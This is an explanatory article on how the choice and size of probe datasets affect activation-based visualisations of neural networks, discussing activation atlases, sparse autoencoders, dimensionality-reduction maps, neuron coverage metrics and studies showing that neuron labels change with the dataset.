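# Dataset coverage and sample size in activation-based visualisations of neural networks

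## Visualisations built from a network's activations

Activation-based visualisation is a family of methods for studying what a trained neural network has learned. A researcher runs a collection of inputs, such as photographs or passages of text, through the network, records the numbers that its internal units produce, and then sorts, maps or averages those numbers into something a person can look at. The collection of inputs is called the probe dataset. The resulting picture depends on the probe dataset as well as the network, because it cannot show a response that none of the inputs provoked.

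### Layers, activation vectors and activation space

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the previous layer's output. Typically, it multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. In the Google blog post *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter (2019) describes an image classifier with about ten layers of hundreds of neurons each. One neuron might respond to a dog's ear, and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line.

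A hypothetical layer of three neurons can illustrate the geometry. Its input is a patch of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Neuron A subtracts the right pixel from the left, neuron B subtracts the left from the right, and neuron C averages the two. If the result is negative, the neuron outputs zero.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
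| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The list (0.6, 0, 0.5) is the layer's activation vector for the first patch. If each neuron has its own axis, this vector is a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Patches that produce similar responses in the layer are close together in this space. The first two points are 0.2 apart, and the first and third are about 0.85 apart.

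Most of this space is empty. A and B can never both be positive, because the left pixel cannot be both brighter and darker than the right, so no patch produces (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). All the points that patches can produce lie on a sheet with one fold. A probe dataset can also miss much of this sheet. If every patch in the dataset were brighter on the left, B would always be zero, and a researcher who saw only the recorded activations might conclude that B did nothing.

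Real layers are much larger. Even if each of 512 neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2^512 combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 154 zeros. That is too many to list, so the methods use samples instead. Researchers assume that the activations from a given kind of input fill only a thin, lower-dimensional region of the space, like the folded sheet above. They call this region the activation manifold. It is an idealisation, and real activations may not have such a simple shape.

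One input usually yields many activation vectors. A convolutional network, the type of image classifier in Carter's post, applies the same neurons to each overlapping patch of a picture, so a single photograph produces hundreds of vectors per layer. A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

### Top-activating examples

The simplest visualisation of a single neuron is a list of the inputs that activated it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and measured a unit's response to every token. They kept the 20 highest-scoring fragments, showed five of them to GPT-4, and asked it what the unit responded to. They skipped any unit whose activation varied in fewer than 20 fragments. A unit that responds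 in one fragment out of 5,000 would therefore get no description, even if it were important when it fired.

Lists of this kind also cover only the top of a unit's range. Cunningham and colleagues plotted the whole range for one coordinate of a small language model's activations. Apostrophes made up a large share of the tokens at high activations but very little of the share at middling and low ones. Someone who read only the top examples could have mistaken the coordinate for an apostrophe detector.

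### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a smaller network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list c of non-negative numbers, most of which should be zero. It then builds a copy x̂ of the original by adding up learned directions, each multiplied by its number in c. These directions form the SAE's dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in c, and α sets the balance between them.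 Researchers then present the dictionary as a set of pages, one per latent, each showing the examples that activate that latent most strongly.

Visualisations of SAE latents depend on two samples of text, one used to train the SAE and one used to supply the example fragments. Cunningham and colleagues trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and drew the fragments from a different collection, OpenWebText. An SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for something absent from its training text, and if a latent represents something absent from the second collection, its page will show nothing useful.

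But more inputs would not fill every gap. When the same researchers replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the language model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40 on the Pile, the collection that had supplied the training data. The dictionary therefore missed some of the information in the activations even though the sample contained it.

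*DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, to an image generator. It illustrates each feature with the five prompts that activate it most and overlays a heat map on each generated image. It displays 256 of the 49,152 features, selected by a score that is higher for features whose activation peaks sharply on certain prompts. A different set of prompts could therefore change which features a reader sees and what each appears to mean.

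### Two-dimensional maps

Lists treat units one at a time, while a map shows each whole activation vector as a dot and places similar vectors near one another. Most of these maps use one of two algorithms.

t-SNE comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. For each vector, the algorithm converts its distances to all the others into probabilities: how likely this vector would be to pick each of the others as a neighbour. Close vectors get high probabilities and distant ones get almost none. A setting (confusingly, also named perplexity) fixes roughly how many neighbours count, typically between 5 and 50. The algorithm then scatters dots on a plane, computes similar probabilities from their positions, and moves the dots in small steps to reduce the mismatch. The effect resembles a set of springs, which pull two dots together if they sit too far apart for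 their similarity and push them away from each other if they sit too close.

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced UMAP in *UMAP: Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection for Dimension Reduction*. The method first builds a graph that links each vector to a chosen number of nearest neighbours. Closer neighbours get stronger links, with distances rescaled according to how crowded each neighbourhood is. UMAP then lays the graph out on a plane, pulling linked dots together and pushing each dot away from a random selection of the rest. Using few neighbours brings out fine detail but tends to break the map into pieces, while using many shows the broad layout but blurs the detail.

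Neither t-SNE nor UMAP can preserve all the distances between points, and the long distances are mostly the ones distorted. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that 11 points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on artificial data. Two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. In a test with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another, but at low perplexity the map showed all three as equidistant. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed clumps that looked like real clusters. McInnes and colleagues report a similar problem with UMAP, which showed chance patterns from random sampling as structure when it used few neighbours.

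A dot's position on the map depends only on the other dots, how many there are, the settings and the random start. The map's area therefore does not measure how much of activation space the sample covers, and the white gaps do not mark what is missing. For example, if the probe dataset contains no pictures of boats, the map does not show a gap where they would have been.

Researchers can also map an SAE's dictionary instead of the activations. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) positions each latent according to its direction, a list of 3,584 numbers, and highlights the latents that a news article activates. The positions are the same for every article, which makes panels easier to compare. The paper cautions that neither the map's shape nor an apparent separation on it is an independent test of whether the groupings are meaningful.

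### The activation atlas

A map of dots shows which activations are similar, but not what they represent. An activation atlas replaces the dots with pictures. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes an atlas built from InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset.

"Activation Atlas" ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network. (OpenAI, whose researchers were co-authors, says "hundreds of thousands of examples" in its announcement.) For each image, it recorded the activation vector at one random position in the layer of interest, avoiding the edges, where the border of the picture distorts the response. This gave a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each. Taking one position per image spreads the sample over as many photographs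 as possible. However, whatever fills a large part of a photograph is more likely to be sampled than a small object in the corner, and nearly all of the vectors the images could have supplied go unused.

UMAP then reduced the million vectors to points on a plane. Carter and colleagues divided the plane into a grid and, for each cell, averaged the original high-dimensional vectors of the points inside it. They then made an image for each cell by optimising a synthetic picture so that the network's response to it grew stronger and pointed more nearly in the direction of the cell's average. These images resemble icons of what the activations in a cell have in common, and the atlas contains no photographs from the dataset. Each cell also carries a label, the ImageNet class that its average activation most supports.

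In the atlas for a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads occupy the top left, with fur, backs and legs below them, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. On the far side are patterns that respond to text, with people above them, although very few ImageNet classes are about people. The researchers used atlases for particular classes to find small image patches that could change the classifier's output, so the icons do reflect something about how the network works.

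Because each cell shows an average, an activation can be present in the sample but absent from the atlas. If a map put the first and third patches of the three-neuron layer into one cell, their average would be (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), which no patch can produce. A handful of unusual vectors among a thousand ordinary ones would barely change the average. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features. They tried standard clustering methods instead of the grid, but subjectively judged the resulting images less interpretable.

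In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image model than the convolutional network. Their model classifies microscope images of tissue. They used t-SNE instead of UMAP and did not need to pick random positions, because the transformer keeps a summary vector for each whole image. For a dataset of 100,000 image patches they drew a 10-by-10 grid, or roughly 1,000 patches per cell. Four pathologists who labelled the synthetic images agreed with one another moderately well on the broad tissue types.

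Carter and colleagues say that the data used to produce the activations must have the same distribution as the data of interest, meaning that different inputs occur with the same probabilities. They sampled from the training set because they wanted to know what the model had learned to recognise. Skin colour is noticeably uniform in the region of the atlas that shows people, and they suspect that this reflects the training photographs. Gustav and colleagues likewise describe their images as specific to both the model and the dataset.

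The other condition is having enough samples to span the whole manifold one wants to observe. Carter and colleagues write that they generally used one million activations but found that 100,000 was "often sufficient". They give no measurement to support that figure, and they do not compare atlases built from the two sample sizes, name the layers for which the smaller one was enough, or define "sufficient". The remark probably reflects practical experience with how atlases look. A sample of 100,000 activations could well be enough to estimate the averages of a few hundred cells reliably and still miss an activation that occurs once in a million draws.

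A sample count also doesn't show where the samples came from. The 100,000 tissue patches in the pathology dataset come from only 86 slides, whereas 100,000 activations collected by the atlas method would come from 100,000 separate photographs. The same number of samples probably doesn't give the same coverage in both cases.

Anyone relying on such a visualisation has to ask which inputs were used to make it and whether different inputs would have changed what it shows. Even well-chosen inputs may not reveal everything, since a network may be capable of responses that none of its training images produce. "Often sufficient" also doesn't specify how many samples are enough for a given layer and purpose.

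## What it means for a sample to cover activation space

Whether a sample of activations is large enough depends on what it should cover. No sample could cover all of activation space, and none needs to, because most of its points do not correspond to any input. The useful targets are smaller, and it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing.

### Four nested sets

In the two-pixel layer, neurons A and B respond to opposite differences in brightness, and neuron C responds to the average. Even this layer has four different sets of points.

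| Set | In the two-pixel layer | What determines it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation space | Every possible list of three numbers | The number of neurons |
| Reachable set | The whole folded sheet | The network's weights and the inputs it accepts |
| Likely region | For patches of photographs, mostly a strip along the fold | The network and the input distribution |
| Sample | A finite number of dots on the sheet | Which inputs the researcher happened to draw |

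The strip lies along the fold because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, which keeps A and B near zero. Patches of scanned text would often have a black pixel next to a white one, so their likely region would extend to the far edges of the sheet. The network and its reachable set would be the same in both cases.

Some of the sample may fall outside the likely region, because that region needs a cut-off. If it is the smallest region that holds 99% of the probability, about one draw in a hundred falls outside it. If the probe dataset comes from a different distribution than the one of interest, most of the sample may fall outside.

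For a real image classifier, the reachable set is far larger than the likely region. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has more than 360,000 digits, and nearly all of those images look like television static. Covering the reachable set would mean covering the network's responses to static. Most people who look at an activation atlas don't want that, though someone worried about strange inputs might want part of it.

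### In what sense activations form a manifold

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses "manifold" for what a sample should span, but doesn't define the word. In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks like flat space with a fixed number of dimensions when you zoom in on any of its points. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, because a small enough patch of it looks like a plane.

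Photographs of a lemon vary in a limited number of ways, such as the lemon's size, its position and the lighting, and small changes in a picture usually produce small changes in the activations. Their activation vectors should therefore lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. The number of dimensions of this surface, called the intrinsic dimension, affects how many samples are needed to cover it.

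Real activations need not form a manifold in the strict sense. Suppose we replace C with a neuron that doubles the left pixel, subtracts the right pixel, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. When the right pixel is brighter, both A and the new neuron output zero, so only B varies and the points form a line. When the left pixel is brighter, A and the new neuron can both vary, and the points fill a flat area. The reachable set is now an area with a line sticking out of it, and no single number of dimensions describes it. A layer with hundreds of neurons that switch off at zero could have many places where parts with different numbers of dimensions meet. A distribution also tends to thin out gradually instead of stopping at an edge, so how far its "manifold" extends depends on the cut-off.

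Carter and colleagues use the same word for the two-dimensional layout. They trace paths across the layout where the number of fruits or people in the icons seems to grow, but warn that they don't know how these paths behave in the original space. An unbroken path in the layout is therefore weak evidence that the sample covers a continuous surface in activation space.

### Coverage by mass, distance and feature

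Measuring coverage by probability mass requires sorting the activations that a distribution can produce into kinds, such as clusters. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the sample's coverage is the sum of pᵢ over the kinds in the sample. The remainder is the missing mass, which statisticians can estimate from the sample. With 99% coverage, the next draw has a 1% chance of being a kind that the sample lacks.

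A sample S covers a target set T at scale ε if every point t in T has some point s in S with ‖t − s‖ ≤ ε. This definition does not depend on how probable the points in T are. The covering number of T at scale ε is the smallest number of points that can cover it.

Coverage by feature requires each feature on a list to be active in at least k of the sampled inputs. Cunningham and colleagues in effect applied this rule with k = 20 when they left rarely active units without a description.

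These definitions can give different results for the same sample. Suppose a layer's activations form two clusters, each with a radius of 1, with their centres 10 apart. Photographs of land animals produce one cluster and photographs of boats produce the other, and a random photograph has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a boat. Let ε be 2, so that any point covers the rest of its cluster, and let k be 20. Every sample in the table includes many photographs of land animals.

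| Boat vectors in the sample | Mass | Distance (ε = 2) | Feature (k = 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.99% | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 100% | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | 100% | Passes | Passes |

A random sample of 10,000 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no boat and a 37% chance of containing exactly one, so two researchers who followed the same procedure could easily reach opposite conclusions about distance coverage.

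Whether a sample covers activation space well enough depends on its purpose. A sample with no boats is adequate for describing what the layer usually does, but not for finding out whether it does anything unusual. Including one photograph of a red boat would reveal that the second cluster exists, but not whether it represents boats, water or the colour red.

Each definition also depends on a choice. Mass coverage depends on how finely the researcher sorts activations into kinds. If every distinct vector counts as its own kind, even a huge sample may cover almost nothing. Distance coverage depends on ε, and on the assumption that distance between vectors reflects differences that matter for the network's computation. Feature coverage depends on a list of features. I think it is the most likely of the three to mislead in practice, because researchers usually compile the list from sampled activations.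 A feature that never appeared in those activations isn't on the list, so its absence doesn't lower the measured coverage.

### Rare clusters, combinations and directions

A sample can pass all of these tests and still produce a picture without the rare cluster. Suppose it contains 20 boat vectors, and the map puts them in a grid cell with 1,980 land-animal vectors. The cell's average is then only 0.1 away from the land-animal average, well within that cluster's normal spread. This could happen even with clusters that are far apart, because if UMAP links each vector to more than 19 neighbours, every boat vector has to link to some land animals. Applying the distance test to the cell averages exposes the problem, since this average is 9.9 away from the centre of the boat cluster. Carter and colleagues tie the grid size to the zoom level in some of their atlases, which helps if the rare vectors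 sit together on the map.

Combinations of features are harder to cover than individual features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so a sample can include every feature many times and still lack most of the ways they could occur together. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simplified network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One of its neurons detects noses and another detects red. Ordinary test images would activate each neuron, but rarely both at once, because few pictures show red noses. If the network mistook red-nosed faces for cars, regular testing would probably never reveal the error.

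In *DeepGauge* (2018), Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues recorded the most active neuron in each layer for each image, then counted the different combinations. In the image classifier VGG-19, 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 combinations. In LeNet-1, a digit recogniser with 52 neurons, 10,000 handwritten digits produced only 76, but the count rose to 3,716 when each combination included the top three neurons per layer. Whether a sample seems to cover the combinations therefore depends heavily on how many neurons each combination includes. *Themis* (2024) describes DeepCT, a criterion based on combinations of neurons within each layer.

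Carter and colleagues acknowledge that atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure" of activations. One of their examples is an icon that resembles both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's top prediction changed to great white shark. The atlas showed the shared feature, but the researchers had to think of the combination and test it. Ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 images, produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. Because the atlas method takes only one position from each photograph, it also discards information about which activations occur together in a picture.

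A visualisation can also show directions instead of samples. Every activation vector is a weighted sum of the neurons' axes, so a full set of axes can express every point in activation space, including the unreachable ones. No sample is complete in this sense, but the axes don't show which points are reachable. For example, separate pictures of what A, B and C respond to would account for all three coordinates of the two-pixel layer without showing that A and B never fire together. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters, which can spell any English word but reveal little about which words people use.

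In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) looked for directions more informative than single neurons. They collected a million activations from InceptionV1 in the same way as the atlas researchers, and used four standard statistical methods to find a small set of directions that accounted for the variation. Then they synthesised images for points along each direction. One of the methods, independent component analysis, recovered all three properties they had built into an artificial bank of edge filters. With 16 directions, it also recovered the seven properties they expected to find in each of InceptionV1's first two layers. They had no quantitative test for the real network, and warned that people more readily notice properties they are looking for.

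Dey and colleagues thought that far fewer than a million activations would probably have been enough. That is plausible for their purpose, because estimating 16 common directions doesn't require an example of every rare activation. But the directions still come from the sample, and the images cover only the range of values observed along each one. The method can also miss directions along which the sample barely varies. A small set of fitted directions therefore doesn't span the whole space, as the full set of axes does, and is still limited by gaps in the sample.

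### Neuron coverage

Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests execute. This doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, where nearly every input runs through the same code. Pei and colleagues found that, for most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold t:

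NC(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, and out(n, x) is neuron n's output for input x. This measure is equivalent to feature coverage with k = 1 and neurons in place of features.

A very small sample can reach full neuron coverage. With a threshold of zero, the patches (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) activate all three neurons of the two-pixel layer, so two samples give 100% coverage but miss almost the whole sheet. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random images of handwritten digits gave close to 100% coverage of a digit classifier.

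Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) rescaled activations to run from 0 to 1 within each layer and measured the coverage of eight networks on sets of 100 images. Average coverage fell from 86% at a threshold of 0 to 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

Ma and colleagues refined the measure by recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and dividing that range into equal sections. Coverage is the share of all sections that the test inputs reach. On VGG-19, 5,000 ImageNet images reached 32% of the sections when each neuron had 1,000 of them, and 13.5% when each had 10,000. Part of that drop is due to sample size, because 5,000 images supply only 5,000 values per neuron and can reach at most half of 10,000 sections, however varied the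 images are.

*DeepGauge* also measured how many of the regions outside neurons' training ranges were reached by test inputs. For another classifier, ResNet-50, the ordinary test images reached 4.1% of these regions, and adding images that an algorithm had altered to fool the network raised the figure to 11.5%. The reachable set thus extends beyond the values seen in training. But section coverage treats each neuron separately, so a sample could reach every section of every neuron and lack most combinations. *DeepGauge*'s pattern counts suggest how many combinations might be missing. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) is therefore too optimistic in treating neuron activity as a way to determine "whether the input has passed through all possible cases".

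Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage makes a better test set. They took two standard algorithms that alter images to make a network err, added a term that rewards more even activation across a layer, and generated 2,095 test sets with varying coverage. For 64 combinations of network, algorithm and threshold, they calculated how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images, and the process pushed the networks' predictions towards certain classes.

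Some of this probably follows from the design, because an algorithm that has to increase coverage has less freedom to search for errors. The average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on the coverage term to 35% with the heaviest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is a poor goal to maximise by itself, not that it is useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes at finding faults more to the search for adversarial inputs than to high coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-driven search and found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage. None of these experiments concerned visualisation, but a measure that rises as images become less natural is a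 doubtful guide to how well a probe dataset represents natural images.

Odena and Goodfellow measure coverage by the distance between whole activation vectors instead of by separate neurons. Their program stores vectors and counts an input as new coverage only if its activation vector is farther than a chosen distance L from every stored vector. Every input the program has run therefore has an activation vector within about L of a stored one, but other inputs may not.

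### The nearest-neighbour coverage score

People who build image generators similarly want to know whether the generated images are as varied as real ones. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) proposed a coverage score that compares activation vectors from real images with those from generated images. They draw a ball around each real vector, extending to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real vectors. (Here k counts neighbours, not appearances of a feature.) The score is the fraction of balls that contain at least one generated vector. They call the union of such balls a "manifold", using the word much more loosely than mathematicians do.

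The same calculation could compare a probe dataset with a reference sample from the distribution of interest. Suppose both come from the same distribution, with N reference vectors and M probe vectors. Pick one reference vector and rank all the others, from both sets, by their distance from it. Every ordering is equally likely. The ball contains no probe vector only if the k nearest vectors all belong to the reference sample. The chance that the nearest one does is (N − 1)/(N + M − 1), the chance that the next one does too is (N − 2)/(N + M − 2), and so on. The expected score is therefore

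1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(N + M − 1)(N + M − 2)…(N + M − k)]

When the two samples are large and equal in size, each of the k factors is close to one half, so the expected score is about 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5. The formula does not depend on the distribution's shape or number of dimensions. Naeem and colleagues checked it on 64-dimensional random data and on 4,096-dimensional activation vectors from photographs of faces, and the results agreed with the formula.

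The score therefore can't show that a sample is large enough. With k = 5, the expected score is 0.971 for two samples of 100 vectors and 0.969 for two samples of a million. In the example with land animals and boats, two samples of 100 photographs would have a 98% chance of containing no boats, and would still typically score about 0.97 because both samples miss the same things.

A low score is more informative than a high one. If a probe dataset scores 0.6 against an equally large sample of the inputs that a network handles in use, and both samples are reasonably large, the two distributions almost certainly differ. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) describes a test in which the generated data became steadily more diverse relative to the real data, yet the coverage score stayed at 1 for most of the increase. It fell to 0 once the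 generated points lay outside the balls.

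## How the choice of dataset changes what a visualisation shows

Several groups have tested how much the probe dataset matters by keeping a network fixed and changing only the inputs. Their results are clearest for top-activating examples and labels for single neurons. Sparse autoencoders are a more complicated case because the choice of data can affect both the dictionary and the examples researchers use to interpret it.

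### Three apparent meanings of one neuron

The best-known case concerns BERT, a 2018 language model that is small and simple by today's standards. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through a standard copy of the model, with no further training.

| Corpus | Contents | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quora Question Pairs | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
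| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wikipedia | A random subset of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Toronto BookCorpus | Sentences from online novels | 198,085 |

BERT adds a special token to the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's activation vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded this vector of 768 numbers in the final layer, then looked at the ten sentences from each corpus that activated a given neuron most.

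On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. On QNLI, its top sentences began with a date and recounted an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a band signing a record contract. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list was consistent, so a researcher with only one corpus would have had no reason to doubt the pattern.

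To see whether neuron 221 was typical, the researchers rated sets of ten sentences for whether they shared a pattern, meaning any property common to at least three of the sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and some contained sentences drawn at random. Two people rated each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the sentences had been chosen.

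| Ten sentences chosen by | Number rated | Both raters found a pattern | Raters disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 38% |

In total, 47 of the 58 sets of top-activating sentences (81%) had a pattern, compared with 14% of the random sets. The patterns covered about seven in ten sentences in the top-activating sets and five in ten in the random sets. The raters varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns. One found 0.56 per direction and another found 1.6. But they didn't know which sets were random, so imagined patterns can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of set.

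The result for random directions most undermines the usual interpretation of top-activating examples. A random direction has no particular role in the network, yet the sentences that activated it most looked as meaningful as a neuron's. A coherent list of top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent what those sentences have in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, after merging patterns with the same meaning. This average is probably rough, because their published counts for neurons add up to only 25 sets over all four corpora, which suggests that they rated few neurons on every corpus. They thought the same thing happened in two earlier layers, but they examined those only informally.

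### Separate regions and local clusters

This is partly because each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. When Bolukbasi and colleagues mapped the sentences with UMAP, the four corpora formed separate clusters. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the stronger evidence is that a linear classifier, which divides a space with flat boundaries, separated the corpora with high accuracy using the original vectors.

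Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that in activation space all the Quora sentences lie within 1 of (0, 0) and all the sentences from novels lie within 1 of (0, 10). The first neuron's top sentence on Quora will be near (1, 0), and its top sentence in the novels will be near (1, 10). Both sentences activate the neuron about equally, but they are about 10 apart and may have nothing in common.

This explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to local clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences farthest along a direction often come from the same small cluster at the edge of the region a corpus occupies. They would resemble one another even if the direction meant nothing, which would explain why random directions did so well.

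The researchers tested this explanation by comparing the distances between the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences all come from one cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. The researchers scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Directions with a pattern averaged 0.026, and directions without one averaged 0.010.

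Across all the data, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but it reached the 0.05 threshold in only two of the four corpora. Both scores are also very low. The test supports the idea that local clustering contributes to the patterns, but only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that it is the main source.

A few unusual sentences can also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences farthest on average from all the others filled 48% of the places in these lists. One question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was on the lists of 56 neurons. Someone browsing those lists might conclude that much of the layer was devoted to song lyrics. The effect persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 1% and 10% of sentences, so unusual sentences don't fully explain it.

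### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept, such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence's vector and moving along the direction, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that a particular dataset occupies. It might lead towards mathematics among Quora questions and towards something else among sentences from novels.
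- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics are close together, but there is no direction along which they steadily become more common.

Top-activating examples can't easily distinguish between these three, because each can produce a list of ten sentences about mathematics. A global concept can also fail to produce such a list. For example, if a neuron's direction combined ten global concepts, its top ten sentences might contain one example of each and appear to have nothing in common.

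The researchers therefore looked at the whole range of activations, not just the top. They took 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus and paired each with all 768 neurons. For every pair, they sorted each corpus's sentences into five equal groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, five frequencies would rise or fall steadily in 2 of 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time.

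Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four. The 1.7% rate expected by chance is for a single corpus, so it can't be compared with that 1.9%. If the corpora's trends were unrelated, multiplying their separate rates gives about a 0.06% chance that a pair would rise in all four or fall in all four. The share of pairs that did so was 1.6%, roughly 25 times as high.

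BERT seems to have some global directions, but only about 7% of the pairs with a steady trend in the novels had one in all four corpora. The tokens with the most such trends were mostly common function words and verbs, such as "can", "is" and "are". This suggests that directions related to grammar are more likely to be global than directions related to subjects like songs or battles, although counting single tokens is a crude way to detect a subject.

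### Different labels from two image collections

Changing the probe dataset has a similar effect on labels for neurons in image classifiers. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) interpreted a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), in which people had marked the objects and parts of objects in each image. Neither was the network's training set.

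One of their methods, NetDissect, labels neurons with the names of objects. For each object, it divides the area where the neuron responds strongly and the object is present by the area covered by either. The object with the highest ratio becomes the neuron's label if that ratio exceeds 0.04. With both datasets, 123 neurons received a label.

According to the paper's main text, 60 of these 123 neurons (49%) received very different labels from the two datasets. The supplement gives 69 (56%). Some inconsistency isn't surprising, because someone has to judge which labels count as very different. Neuron 9 received similar labels, "plant" on ADE20k and "potted plant" on Pascal, while neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" on one dataset and "horse" on the other.

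A neuron could respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case both labels would be right but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the threshold for both labels. Some of the disagreements probably come from weak labels. Neuron 257, for example, was labelled "tent" on ADE20k with a score of 0.042, barely over the threshold. Its Pascal label, "bus", scored 0.279, a much better match that someone using only ADE20k would have missed.

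Another method, TCAV, looks for a direction that represents each object instead of matching individual neurons to objects. It trains a linear classifier on the network's activations to separate images with the object from images without it, and the classifier's weights form a concept vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted two vectors, one per dataset, for each of 32 fairly common objects and parts. They then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

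The average similarity was only 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to the table. The two vectors for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.267, and the two for "rock" had −0.024. The similarity of two random directions in this 512-neuron layer would typically differ from zero by about 0.04. Yet the vectors worked well within their own datasets. Given an image with the object and one without it, an ADE20k vector gives the first a higher score 92% of the time, on average, and a Pascal vector 88% of the time.

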